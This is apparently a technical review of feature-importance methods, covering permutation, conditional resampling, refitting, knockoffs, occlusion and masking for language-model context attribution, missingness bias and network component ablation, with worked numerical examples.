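Gregorutti and colleagues also computed scores from forests of 1,000 trees. The scores, averaged over 100 simulations, followed the formulas as the researchers varied c, τ and the group size (up to 62). These results do not rule out that forests have the bias Hooker and colleagues found, because every feature belonged to the correlated group, leaving no independent feature for the group to outrank.

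### A test for extrapolation

Since permutation importance is cheap and most of the alternatives are not, it would help to know when its scores are safe to use. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests that measures how far the shuffled rows lie from the training rows behind their predictions. It works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the table before training the forest.
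2. Shuffle a feature. For each shuffled row, find the training rows that share a leaf with it in any tree, and compute their average distance from it.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column, and average the row-by-row differences between the two distances.
4. Swap the two distances at random within rows, recompute the average difference, and repeat many times. The p-value is the proportion of these averages that are more extreme than the real one.

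The random column is independent of everything else, so shuffling it produces rows like those in the original data. If shuffling a real feature gives consistently longer distances than shuffling the random column, the forest is extrapolating.

In one simulation, the target was the sum of eight features plus noise, and two of the features had a correlation of 0.75. With 500 rows, the p-values for the correlated pair were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence when the first two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These are strongly dependent but have zero correlation, so a table of correlations would not show the dependence. For groups of three features with a correlation of only 0.25, most p-values were between about 0.3 and 0.75, and the scores were barely inflated.

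In a dataset of 178 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements, the features with the most inflated scores, including proline and alcohol, tended to have the lowest p-values. Foote and Krizanc advise against a fixed cut-off of 0.05 because a small distortion can reorder features whose scores are close.

They judged inflation by comparing permutation importance with conditional importance, which redraws a feature from its distribution given the other features. This comparison overstates the problem. In the eight-feature simulation, a perfect model would give each of the correlated features a permutation score of 2 and a conditional score of 2 × (1 − 0.75²) = 0.875, so the two would differ by more than a factor of two even with no bad predictions. A low p-value shows that the forest is predicting far from its training data, but not whether those predictions are wrong or how much they change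 the score.

The test also fails when there are many features, because distances between points become more alike as dimensions are added. With 50 to 150 rows, the p-values for correlated features rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, whichever distance measure Foote and Krizanc used. Their workaround is sparse principal component analysis, which combines the features into a few new ones, each built from a limited number of the originals. It reduced 150 simulated features in six correlated blocks to six components that passed the test.

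The workaround was less convincing on gene data from prostate cancer patients and healthy people. Foote and Krizanc reduced 630 genes to seven components, and three of these still had lower p-values and larger gaps between the two kinds of importance. The test set had only 34 rows, so the evidence for or against the workaround was weak. A component's score is also a poor measure of the importance of any single gene in it.

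### The case for plain shuffling

All of this criticism assumes that the analyst wants to learn about the data. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat a score as an estimate of the score the true function would give, and set aside measuring how important a feature is to the model, which they call a "model audit". In an audit, the prediction for a shuffled row is not an error, because it is what the model would output for that input.

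In the toy forest, for example, the positive score for x2 correctly reflects the forest's reliance on x2, since one of its two trees uses only that feature, but it is wrong as a description of the data. If x2 came from a sensor that broke and began to give random readings in its usual range, the forest's error would rise by about as much as it does under shuffling. Conditional importance would be close to zero and would not reveal this risk.

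Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, make a related argument for judging a fixed model by the direct effect of each feature. Suppose a linear model has equal coefficients on two features with a strong negative correlation. The two terms nearly cancel across the data, so the output hardly varies, and a measure that divides up the output's variance would assign both features almost no importance. But if someone later controls the two features separately, a one-unit change in either will move the output by its full coefficient. Zhu and Apley consider such underestimates as serious a problem as extrapolation.

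However, they do not recommend shuffling. Their own measure adds up the effects of many small changes to a feature, so the model only makes predictions for inputs close to the data. In their experiments, it ranked features much as shuffling did when the fitted model extrapolated well, and more reliably when the model did not.

The defence therefore holds when the shuffled combinations could reach the model through a broken sensor, a data-entry mistake or a deliberate change to one input. It is weak for the telescope data, because the software computes the density from the other three columns, so a faulty width would change the density too. Shuffling all four columns together keeps every row consistent with the formula, but gives only one score for the whole group.

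## Conditional resampling and refitting

Conditional resampling and refitting avoid the impossible rows that shuffling creates. Both take more computation than shuffling, and they measure only what a feature adds when all the others are already available.

### The procedures and their cost

Conditional importance compares the fixed model's error before and after the redraw:

conditional importance of j = error with feature j redrawn given the other features − baseline error

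1. Fit a sampler, which is a model of feature j's distribution given the other features. The sampler does not use the target.
2. For each test row, draw a new value of feature j that fits the row's other values. A July row in the bicycle table would get another summer temperature, not a January one.
3. Run the fixed model on the altered rows and record its average loss.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, average the losses and subtract the baseline error.

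Strobl and colleagues introduced this score for random forests in 2008. Their procedure, as Zhu and Apley describe it, first finds the features that are highly correlated with feature j. It then divides the rows into bins at the points where each tree splits those features, and shuffles feature j only within each bin. If many features are correlated with j, narrow bins hold too few rows to shuffle, while shuffling within wide bins still produces some implausible combinations of feature values.

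Relative importance, which König and colleagues proposed, redraws a feature's values conditional on a set G of other features that the analyst chooses. It equals permutation importance when G is empty and conditional importance when G contains all the other features. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether a particular set of biomarkers could replace another one. The draws ignore any dependence on features outside G, so a small G can still produce implausible rows.

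Refitting importance needs no sampler:

refitting importance of j = error of a new model trained without j − error of the original model

The analyst trains both models with the same learner and settings and tests them on the same held-out rows. The 12 bicycle features require 12 extra models, and repeating the comparison over 15 random splits of the data raises that to 180. Burk and colleagues point out that learners with a random element may also need several fits per feature before the scores stabilize.

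The permute-and-relearn variant shuffles the column and then trains a new model on the altered table. The new model learns to ignore the shuffled column. Hooker and Mentch consider this a better statistical comparison than dropping the column, because the original and new models are trained on the same number of columns.

| Score | What happens to the feature | Training needed for p features |
|---|---|---|
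| Permutation | Shuffled across all rows | The original model |
| Conditional | Redrawn given all other features | The original model and a sampler |
| Relative | Redrawn given a chosen set G | The original model and a sampler |
| Refitting (LOCO) | Deleted before training | The original model and p new ones |
| Permute-and-relearn | Shuffled before training | The original model and p new ones per shuffle |

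### A correlated pair, worked through

Suppose y = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that the model is exact, so the baseline error is zero and extrapolation does no harm. With squared loss, the scores are:

| Procedure | x1 alone | x1 and x2 as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 7.6 |
| Conditional resampling | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 3.8 |

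The shuffling score follows from the rule for linear models: 2 × coefficient² × variance = 2 × 1² × 1 = 2.

Conditional resampling changes x1 much less. Given x2, the mean of x1 is 0.9·x2 and its variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The old and new values are independent draws from this distribution, so the average squared change is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38.

Refitting without x1 produces a model that uses only x2. Its best prediction is 1.9·x2, which is x2 plus 0.9·x2, the best estimate of x1 given x2. The remaining error is x1 − 0.9·x2, with variance 0.19. This is half the conditional score because the refitted model uses the mean of x1 given x2, whereas conditional resampling draws x1 at random from its distribution given x2, which adds the same variance again.

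The factor of two holds beyond this example. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove that under squared error, and with the best possible predictors, the conditional score is always twice the refitting score. They halve the conditional score in its definition so that the two are equal. Under other losses, the two scores can differ by more than a constant factor.

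Permute-and-relearn also gives 0.19 here, because the shuffled x1 carries no information and the new model is again 1.9·x2. This contradicts a theorem by Hooker and Mentch that, for linear models, the permute-and-relearn score is twice the refitting score. The discrepancy would not affect a ranking. In their simulations with linear models, random forests and neural networks, all the conditional and retraining scores ranked the features in about the same order.

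Relative importance falls between shuffling and full conditioning. If x1 has a correlation of 0.5 with a third column, redrawing x1 given only that column leaves it with a conditional variance of 0.75 and gives a score of 1.5.

For the group column of the table, shuffling x1 and x2 as a block keeps each pair of values together, so the prediction changes by the difference between two independent sums. Each sum has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so the score is twice that, 7.6. Conditional resampling gives the same result because no other features remain to condition on. A model refitted without either feature can only predict the mean, and its error is 3.8.

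The two individual refitting scores add up to 0.38, a tenth of the pair's joint score. Hooker and Mentch note that no combination of one-feature scores recovers the joint score, and they regard removing or shuffling pairs together and then retraining as the most reliable check. Twelve features form 66 pairs, few enough to retrain a fast learner for each one. For tables with more features, analysts usually use subject knowledge to define groups, such as all the weather columns.

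A group can also matter less than its members' individual shuffling scores suggest. If the correlation were −0.9, shuffling x1 alone would still give a score of 2, but shuffling the pair as a block would give only 0.4, because the two features nearly cancel in real rows.

### Choosing a sampler

A conditional score is only as good as its sampler. Suppose the sampler for the correlated pair underestimates the correlation as 0.7. It would draw x1 with a mean of 0.7·x2 and a variance of 0.51, and the score would be 0.74 instead of 0.38. A sampler that misses part of the dependence therefore pushes the score back towards the shuffling result. The software package by Burk and colleagues offers four kinds:

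| Sampler | Source of the new value | Data it can handle | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | A joint normal distribution | Numerical | Wrong if the features are far from jointly normal |
| Conditional inference trees | Training rows in the same leaf of a tree | Numerical and categorical | Large leaves blur the dependence |
| Adversarial random forests | Simple distributions within the leaves of a forest | Numerical and categorical | More time and memory |
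| Knockoffs | An artificial copy of the whole table | Mostly numerical | Usable for conditional importance only |

An adversarial random forest learns to tell real rows from synthetic ones. The algorithm improves the synthetic rows until the forest can no longer tell the difference, then samples from the forest's leaves. For one penguin on Torgersen Island with a bill 39.1 mm long and a body mass of 3,750 g, the sampler drew a new mass of 4,298 g, which fits the island, the bill and the other measurements.

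Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, built without using the target. Swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. This property supports conditional predictive impact, a significance test for each feature that compares the model's loss on each row with the original feature and with its knockoff.

Burk and colleagues demonstrate the difference on generated data with y = 2·x1 + x3 plus a little noise. A third feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but no effect of its own. With a random forest, shuffling gave scores of 6.67 for x1, 1.82 for x3 and 0.15 for x2. Knockoffs gave 3.06 for x1, 1.87 for x3 and 0.004 for x2, and the test did not distinguish x2 from a useless feature (adjusted p-value 0.11). The score for x3 barely changed, as expected for an independent feature.

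The Gaussian sampler is fast but has limits on tables with categorical features. Burk and colleagues compared their package with another on the bicycle data, after converting all categories to numbers. The two packages gave similar permutation importances but different conditional importances for the year and for whether a day was a working day, probably because they implement the Gaussian sampler slightly differently and neither version suits a column with two values. Conditional trees or adversarial forests are safer for mixed tables. Refitting avoids the problem, but Ewald and colleagues consider it unclear which approach works better in practice. Conditional resampling requires a good model of the feature given the other features, while refitting requires a good model of the target given those other features.

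### Shuffling residuals on a normal scale

A simpler way to redraw a feature is to predict it from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors, or residuals. In a row of the correlated pair with x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 1, the predicted x1 is 0.9, so the residual is 0.3. If the shuffle replaces it with a residual of −0.5 from another row, the new x1 is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Fisher and colleagues suggested this approach, which works when the residuals have the same spread for all values of the other features.

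Often they do not. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.97 plus a borrowed residual of 0.08 gives 1.05, a value that cannot occur. Borgonovo and colleagues fix this by shuffling the residuals on a different scale:

1. Replace each value by its normal score, which is the value at the same rank position in a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, and the value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
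2. Predict the normal scores of feature j from those of the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by matching rank positions.
5. Run the fixed model on the altered table and compute the rise in error.

The last conversion keeps every new value within the range of the original column. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning their normal scores are jointly normal. They also propose a version that generates Gaussian knockoffs on the normal scale instead of shuffling residuals.

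They tested both versions on the ten-feature simulation in which shuffling had overstated the importance of a correlated pair. As the correlation between x1 and x2 rises from 0 to 0.9, the correct conditional score of x1 falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332. The correct shuffling score stays at 0.1667, so the fall reflects both a change in what the score measures and the removal of extrapolation. The reference values contain a small numerical error. The nonzero values for the eight independent features rise by about 5% when they should not change, and an exact calculation for x1 gives 0.034 rather than 0.0332.

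Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear model, a neural network and a random forest on 2,000 rows and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. With shuffled residuals, the scores from the linear model and the network nearly matched the reference values. The forest's scores varied more, because a better replacement rule cannot make up for a poor fit. The forest explained 85% of the variance in new data, against 99% for the other two models.

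The Boston housing data, with 506 rows and 13 features, gave a more extreme result. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted home prices, in thousands of dollars, with a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. It explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large residential lots, raised the squared error by about 220. This is implausibly large, because replacing the entire model with the average price would raise the error by only about 77, from about 7 to the target's variance of 84. When they shuffled residuals on the normal scale instead, ZN's score fell to 0.72 and the crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. Property tax and access to highways became the top two features.

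Shuffling also inflated the neural network's scores for property tax and highway access, but it barely affected the random forest's scores. The regression was probably affected most because products of features can become very large for unusual combinations. Plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling is a quick way to find such cases. For ZN, the shuffled predictions had a long tail of extreme prices, which disappeared under the restricted method.

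With the knockoff version, however, ZN still scored 54, about 75 times its score with shuffled residuals. Both versions have a guarantee under the same assumption, so a gap this large suggests that the assumption fails for these data. ZN is zero in most rows, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce. The results are convincing evidence that 220 was wrong, but they do not establish that 0.72 is right.

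### The objection from shared information

In the ten-feature simulation, x1 has a coefficient of 1 and x7 has a coefficient of 0.5. But at a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score of x1 is lower than x7's score of 0.042. Zhu and Apley object to this kind of result. For a linear model with standard normal features, they derive a conditional score of 2·b²·(1 − c²), where b is the feature's coefficient and c is its correlation with one other feature. The score goes to zero as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, however large the coefficient. If an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.5 were added to the correlated pair, it would score 0.5 and outrank both x1 and x2, which would each score 0.38.

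Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the score. A low conditional score is appropriate for deciding whether to drop a near-duplicate column, but poorly suited to explaining what drives the model's predictions. Two recent methods serve the second purpose.

Zhu and Apley's method uses accumulated local effects. It divides a feature's range into intervals that contain equal numbers of rows. For each row, it moves the feature from the lower end of its interval to the upper end, holds the other features fixed and records the change in prediction. It joins these changes end to end across the intervals to form a set of curves, and the score is the variance of the curves. In a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, however correlated the features are, so x1 and x2 score 1 each.

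The method needs no sampler and no retraining. In one test, Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on a fresh sample of 200 rows with two nearly identical features of similar importance. On a square-root scale, the two features' accumulated scores differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.14 for their permutation scores. In the network where the permutation scores differed most, one feature scored 0.20 and the other 0.93.

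When features interact, the result depends on which small changes the method joins. One of Zhu and Apley's two versions gives inflated scores for jagged models such as forests, and they designed the other to reduce the inflation. Borgonovo and colleagues also built two scores from local effects, one of which ranked the ten simulated features incorrectly.

Du and colleagues propose disentangled importance, which divides credit for shared information among correlated features. It first transforms the features into independent variables using optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It then computes each new variable's refitting score, which correlation can no longer distort. Finally, it distributes these scores to the original features according to how strongly each feature varies with each new variable.

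For the correlated pair, this gives x1 and x2 a score of 1.9 each, the same as their Shapley values. The two scores add up to 3.8, the full variance of the target, whereas the refitting scores leave 3.42 of that variance unassigned.

The drawback is that a feature can receive credit even when y does not depend on it. If y depended on x1 alone, x2 would still receive about 0.41 out of a total of 1, only because it is correlated with x1. Du and colleagues intend this, and they warn against reading a high score as a sign that a feature is indispensable. The scores also depend on the chosen transformation. As the correlation in the pair approaches 1, each feature's score approaches 2, but for two identical columns, Du and colleagues also work through a transformation that gives each of them the full 4. They therefore describe the method as a family of scores, and anyone who reports one should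 state the transformation.

### Dependence and causation

A non-zero score can be evidence that a feature and the target are statistically dependent, but the kind of dependence and the conditions differ between methods. Ewald and colleagues collected the rules, some with new proofs:

| Non-zero score | What it establishes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | The feature and the target are dependent | Given the target, the feature is independent of the other features |
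| Relative | They are dependent given the set G | Given G and the target, the feature is independent of the features outside G |
| Conditional | They are dependent given all other features | The sampler is correct |
| Refitting | They are dependent given all other features | Both models are the best possible for squared or cross-entropy loss |

Cross-entropy is a loss for predicted probabilities that grows as the model gives the true outcome a lower probability.

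The rule for conditional importance is the strongest because it holds even for a bad model. If a feature adds no information about the target beyond the other features, its real and redrawn values are statistically interchangeable, so any fixed model has the same expected loss with either. Refitting does not have this guarantee, because two imperfect models can differ in error for reasons unrelated to the information in the removed feature. For example, the learning algorithm may find a better fit when it has fewer features to search.

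Permutation importance has the strictest condition, and independent features are not enough to satisfy it. In the earlier example of two fair coin tosses, neither toss alone carries information about the target, yet shuffling either one ruins a perfect model's predictions.

Unconditional dependence is easier to establish with a model trained on the feature alone. In the correlated pair, x1 alone reduces the squared error from 3.8 to 0.19.

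A score of zero is harder to interpret, partly because the model may have missed a real relation. Even the best model for squared error makes no use of a feature that affects the target's spread but not its average. If wind made daily bicycle rentals more erratic without changing their average, its score would be zero under every method in the table. Du and colleagues prove that under squared error, a conditional or refitting score of zero means only that the feature does not improve the best prediction of the average. To conclude that the feature and the target are independent given the other features, the analyst needs cross-entropy loss and a model that predicts the best possible probabilities.

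Small scores can also be mistaken for zero. Ewald and colleagues tested the rules on generated data with y = x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus noise, where x4 was a slightly noisy copy of x3. Conditional resampling and refitting both singled out x5, and they treat it as the only feature that adds information to the rest. But x4 also adds some, because y depends on x4 itself and x3 only approximates it. An exact model would give x4 a conditional score of 0.04 and x5 a score of 4.02, so x4's bar on a chart would be about 1% as long as x5's.

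No score in the table establishes causation, and conditioning on more features can make the scores more misleading about causes. The lamp that warms the roof thermometer has a refitting score of 0.5, although it has no effect on cyclists. A real cause can also score zero. If the season affected rentals only through temperature and daylight, and the data included both, the season would add no further information. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires an experiment or outside knowledge of which features influence which.

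## Removing parts of a single input or of a network

Permutation, conditional resampling and refitting all measure error over many rows. To explain one prediction, such as the label on a photograph or a chatbot's answer, a method can instead replace part of the input and record how much the output changes. Shuffling is rarely an option here, because the same pixel or word position holds something different in every input. The analyst must therefore choose the replacement, and that choice can change the scores substantially.

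### Covering one part at a time

The simplest method is occlusion, which replaces one part of the input at a time and scores that part by how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded an image classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". This showed that the classifier was using the dog and not just its surroundings. The paper also shows that a strong response inside a network is poor evidence that the output depends on it. In a picture of a car, the strongest response in the network's fifth layer was to some text on the car, but the classification depended most on a wheel.

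For a language model, the removed part may be a word, a sentence or a retrieved document, and the output is usually the log-probability of a fixed answer. If removing a passage lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the passage scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Occlusion needs one model run per part. It does not need access to gradients, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes. It is still in regular use, and *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, includes it among four perturbation methods.

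### Parts that can stand in for each other

Occlusion fails when two parts carry the same evidence. Take f = min(x1 + x2, 1) at the point (1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both score 0, although replacing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient at this point is also zero. The replacement value matters too. If it were 0.5 instead of 0, replacing both features would leave the output at 1.

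Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found this kind of overlap in language models. They gave models cybersecurity questions along with six relevant passages, and ranked the passages using several methods. Qwen3-32B recovered all the accuracy gained from the full context when given only the three passages ranked highest by a method called TracLLM. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other three must have supplied much of the same information.

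The duplicate can also be in the model's weights. If a model already knows a fact from training, deleting the passage that states it may not change the answer. Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on the documents behind three of the six passages. They then compared the rankings from each of four attribution methods before and after this training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. They also adapted the methods to identify which passages held content the model had already learned. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

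Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, which is too harsh if the scores are meant to describe the effect of the text. A model that can produce the fact without the passage does depend less on that passage. But users can't tell from a near-zero score whether a passage is irrelevant or supports the answer, so a system that discarded low-scoring passages could lose the evidence needed to check the answer.

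### Random masks and their successors

Replacing many parts at once exposes redundancy within the input. A mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that says how far to keep each part (1) or replace it (0). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, score a pixel by the average output over random masks that keep it:

RISE score of pixel i = average output over the masks in which pixel i is kept

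They draw each mask on a coarse grid, enlarge it smoothly to the image's size and shift it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would require far more samples, and the scattered changes could affect the classifier unpredictably. On a photograph of sheep that a classifier had partly labelled "cow", the method traced that label to the one black sheep.

In the redundancy example, suppose each mask keeps each feature with probability 1/2. The output is 1 whenever x1 or x2 is kept, so both features score 1. A third feature with no effect would score 0.75, the average output over all masks. RISE therefore detects both redundant features, but only the differences between its scores are meaningful, since even a feature with no effect has a positive score.

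Methods for language models often fit a simple model to the masked runs. ContextCite (2024) removes random sets of passages and fits a weighted sum that predicts the answer's probability from which passages remain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that the sum predicts log(p/(1 − p)) instead of the probability p, because a weighted sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It also describes fitting the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most of them to zero. Since an answer usually relies on only a few passages, the fit can work with fewer runs than there are passages.

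Fitting a weighted sum to the four rows of the redundancy table by ordinary least squares gives each feature a weight of 0.5. This is better than the zeros from occlusion, but the sum predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both features are present, and 0.25 instead of 0 when neither is. The exact formula is x1 + x2 − x1·x2, where 1 means a feature is kept and 0 means it is replaced. The last term is an interaction, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

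*SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) recover such interactions from random masks. In one input of 128 sentences, the three-way interaction that SPEX ranked highest was between three sentences that people had labelled as belonging together. An input of that size has 2¹²⁸ possible masks. ProxySPEX used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for n parts, or 1,792 to 7,168 masks for 128 sentences. Its predictions on 1,000 new masks per input kept improving with more training masks after LASSO's had levelled off.

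Others keep the one-at-a-time score and try to make it cheaper. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), exact scores take n runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all n scores together:

1. Let each token's mask value slide smoothly from 1 to 0, so that the model's attention gives the token less and less weight.
2. Write the output as a Taylor series around the full prompt. One backward pass gives the exact first-order term for every token.
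3. Estimate the higher-order terms for all tokens at once from derivatives along random directions.
4. Compute the exact score for the few tokens whose estimates look least certain.

If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, the number of calls needed for an error of about ε is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε and doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method using the same kind of call can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes derivatives, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

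Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using a prompt with 12 short passages on unrelated subjects. The seventh passage contained the answer to the question, the colour that a ceramic coating turns when heated. Removing that passage caused the largest fall in the answer's log-probability. The Taylor terms for the other passages shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires. But 12 ordinary runs would have given the exact scores, as Liaw and colleagues acknowledge, so the reduction in computation on long prompts is still theoretical. The method also has the same weakness as the score it estimates, because both would give two redundant passages scores near zero.

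### What to put in the gap

Suppose a model's output is 10 times the brightness of a patch, and the patch has brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Replacing the patch with black gives it a score of 8, a mid-grey of 0.5 gives 3, and white gives −2. A patch that is already black scores 0 when the replacement is black, even if the model relies on its darkness.

| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Main drawback |
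|---|---|---|
| Zero or another fixed value | A black or coloured patch | The patch may look like an object |
| Mean | A grey patch | Same as above |
| Blur | A smooth version of the region | Coarse shapes and colours remain |
| Mask or padding token | A placeholder for the word | The model may not have learned to ignore it |
| Deletion | A shorter input | The remaining words may mean something else |
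| Draw from a generative model | Plausible new content | The new content may restore the evidence |

Deleting words from text can be misleading. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while replacing it with a placeholder leaves the meaning open. ReAgent, another method described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replaces each token with plausible alternatives. Liaw and colleagues block attention to a token, which avoids a placeholder and keeps the other tokens in their original positions.

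Filling removed regions with a fixed value can add false evidence to an image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they start from a blurred image when adding regions back. When removing regions, they use a constant colour, because good classifiers can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also mixes replacement methods when testing explanations of models that read both images and text. It blurs image regions and replaces words in the question with padding tokens, in at most 20 groups to save model runs.

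Covert and colleagues argue that the only rule consistent with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over draws from the removed part's distribution given the parts that remain. A generative model can approximate such draws, but the same problem then arises as in tables with correlated columns. If an image model redraws a dog's left ear from the rest of its head, it will probably draw another dog ear, and the ear will score close to zero.

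Researchers disagree about whether mask tokens are a valid way to remove words from an input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) rejects zeros and means as replacements because they add artificial signals, and treats a mask token as a clean way to cancel a word's meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a perturbation as valid only if the model has trained on inputs perturbed in that way. This stricter condition seems right. BERT and similar models learn by filling in mask tokens, but most models that generate text are never trained on them, so a mask token is another unfamiliar input.

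The removal rule can even reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation is faithful. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations in several languages, both by deleting words and by replacing them with retrieved text. For Llama 3.1, replacement lowered the faithfulness score compared with deletion, to 35% on Hindi and 37% on Chinese, both worse than chance. For GPT-2 on Hindi, replacement raised the score from 65% to 69%.

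### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares in photographs and had ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classify the altered images. It labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Across many photographs, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. This systematic shift is called missingness bias. Once a quarter of an image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content.

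An occlusion score correctly records the network's response to the black squares, but that response mixes the effect of losing the content with the effect of adding a grid pattern. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same network with eight replacement colours and compared the top-ranked regions for every pair of colours. The rankings agreed hardly more than random ones.

One remedy is to use a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set, so an analyst can leave patches out instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, the predictions kept their normal spread of classes, and when a prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Another remedy is to train the network on images with half of the patches blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50. But the scores then describe the retrained network,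 which may not use the same evidence as the original.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, looked for a cheaper fix. They began with a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed its prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and clean inputs:

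missingness bias = sum over classes of q × ln(q/p)

Here p is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to a class, and q is the corresponding share for altered inputs. The measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal.

Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, without changing the model itself. It replaces the list of logits z for an altered input with W·z + b. Sridhar and colleagues choose W and b so that the corrected prediction matches the model's own prediction on the clean input as often as possible. With four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers, and fitting them took seconds. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they fit a separate correction for each fraction removed.

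On one of three medical image datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009. If a two-class model splits its clean predictions evenly, a bias of 0.17 means it assigns about 78% of altered inputs to one class, and a bias of 0.009 means about 57%. On the brain scans, the correction also improved the LIME and SHAP rankings, in that the top-ranked regions alone preserved more of the model's original confidence.

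Retraining remained the best method for the brain scans, with a bias of 0.0007. Sridhar and colleagues found that a single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining, so much of MCal's advantage elsewhere may come from fitting several corrections. XGBoost, a learner based on decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

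The success of such a small correction suggests that much of the bias is a shift in the outputs. If black patches add about 2 to the "healthy" logit wherever they appear, subtracting 2 repairs the prediction, but no adjustment to the outputs can restore the correct prediction if the patches stop the network from recognising the tumour at all. The fitting target is also questionable, because it rewards the answer "tumour" even when the patches cover the whole tumour. The bias measure depends only on overall class shares, so random guesses in the right proportions would score a perfect zero. The accuracy and ranking tests are therefore better evidence for MCal than the fall in bias.

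### Ablating and swapping components

The same procedure works on parts of a network, such as a single neuron, a layer or an attention head, which moves information between tokens. To ablate one of these components, the analyst sets its value to zero or to its average, runs the rest of the network as usual and records the change in output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this for words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units. They also looked for removals that improved a decision, which can reveal that the model was relying on the wrong thing.

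Zero is as arbitrary here as black is in a photograph. If a neuron's value normally stays between 4 and 6, later layers have never had to deal with a 0. An interchange intervention instead takes the replacement from a second input:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The key on the shelf" and "The keys on the shelf".
2. Run the network on the second input and store the component's value.
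3. Run the network on the first input, but give the component its stored value. Later components respond to the change.
4. Record how far the output moves towards the answer for the second input.

For these sentences, a suitable output is the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are". If the difference is 4 in the normal run and 1 after the swap, the component scores 3. Researchers average these scores over many pairs of inputs.

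The swapped value is one that the network produces on a real input, so it is less likely than a zero to disrupt later layers. The combination can still be unusual, since one component now encodes a plural subject while the others encode a singular one. The choice of pair also affects what the score can detect. A head that identifies the subject of the sentence may be essential to choosing the verb, but if it behaves the same way in both sentences, swapping its value changes nothing, even though ablating it would reveal its importance.

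Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also define a soft version, which applies a mask value α between 0 and 1 to each component:

new value = α × the component's own value + (1 − α) × its value on the second input

The component runs normally when α = 1, and its value is fully replaced when α = 0. The component's own value is recomputed from the current outputs of earlier components, so the formula works when many components change at once.

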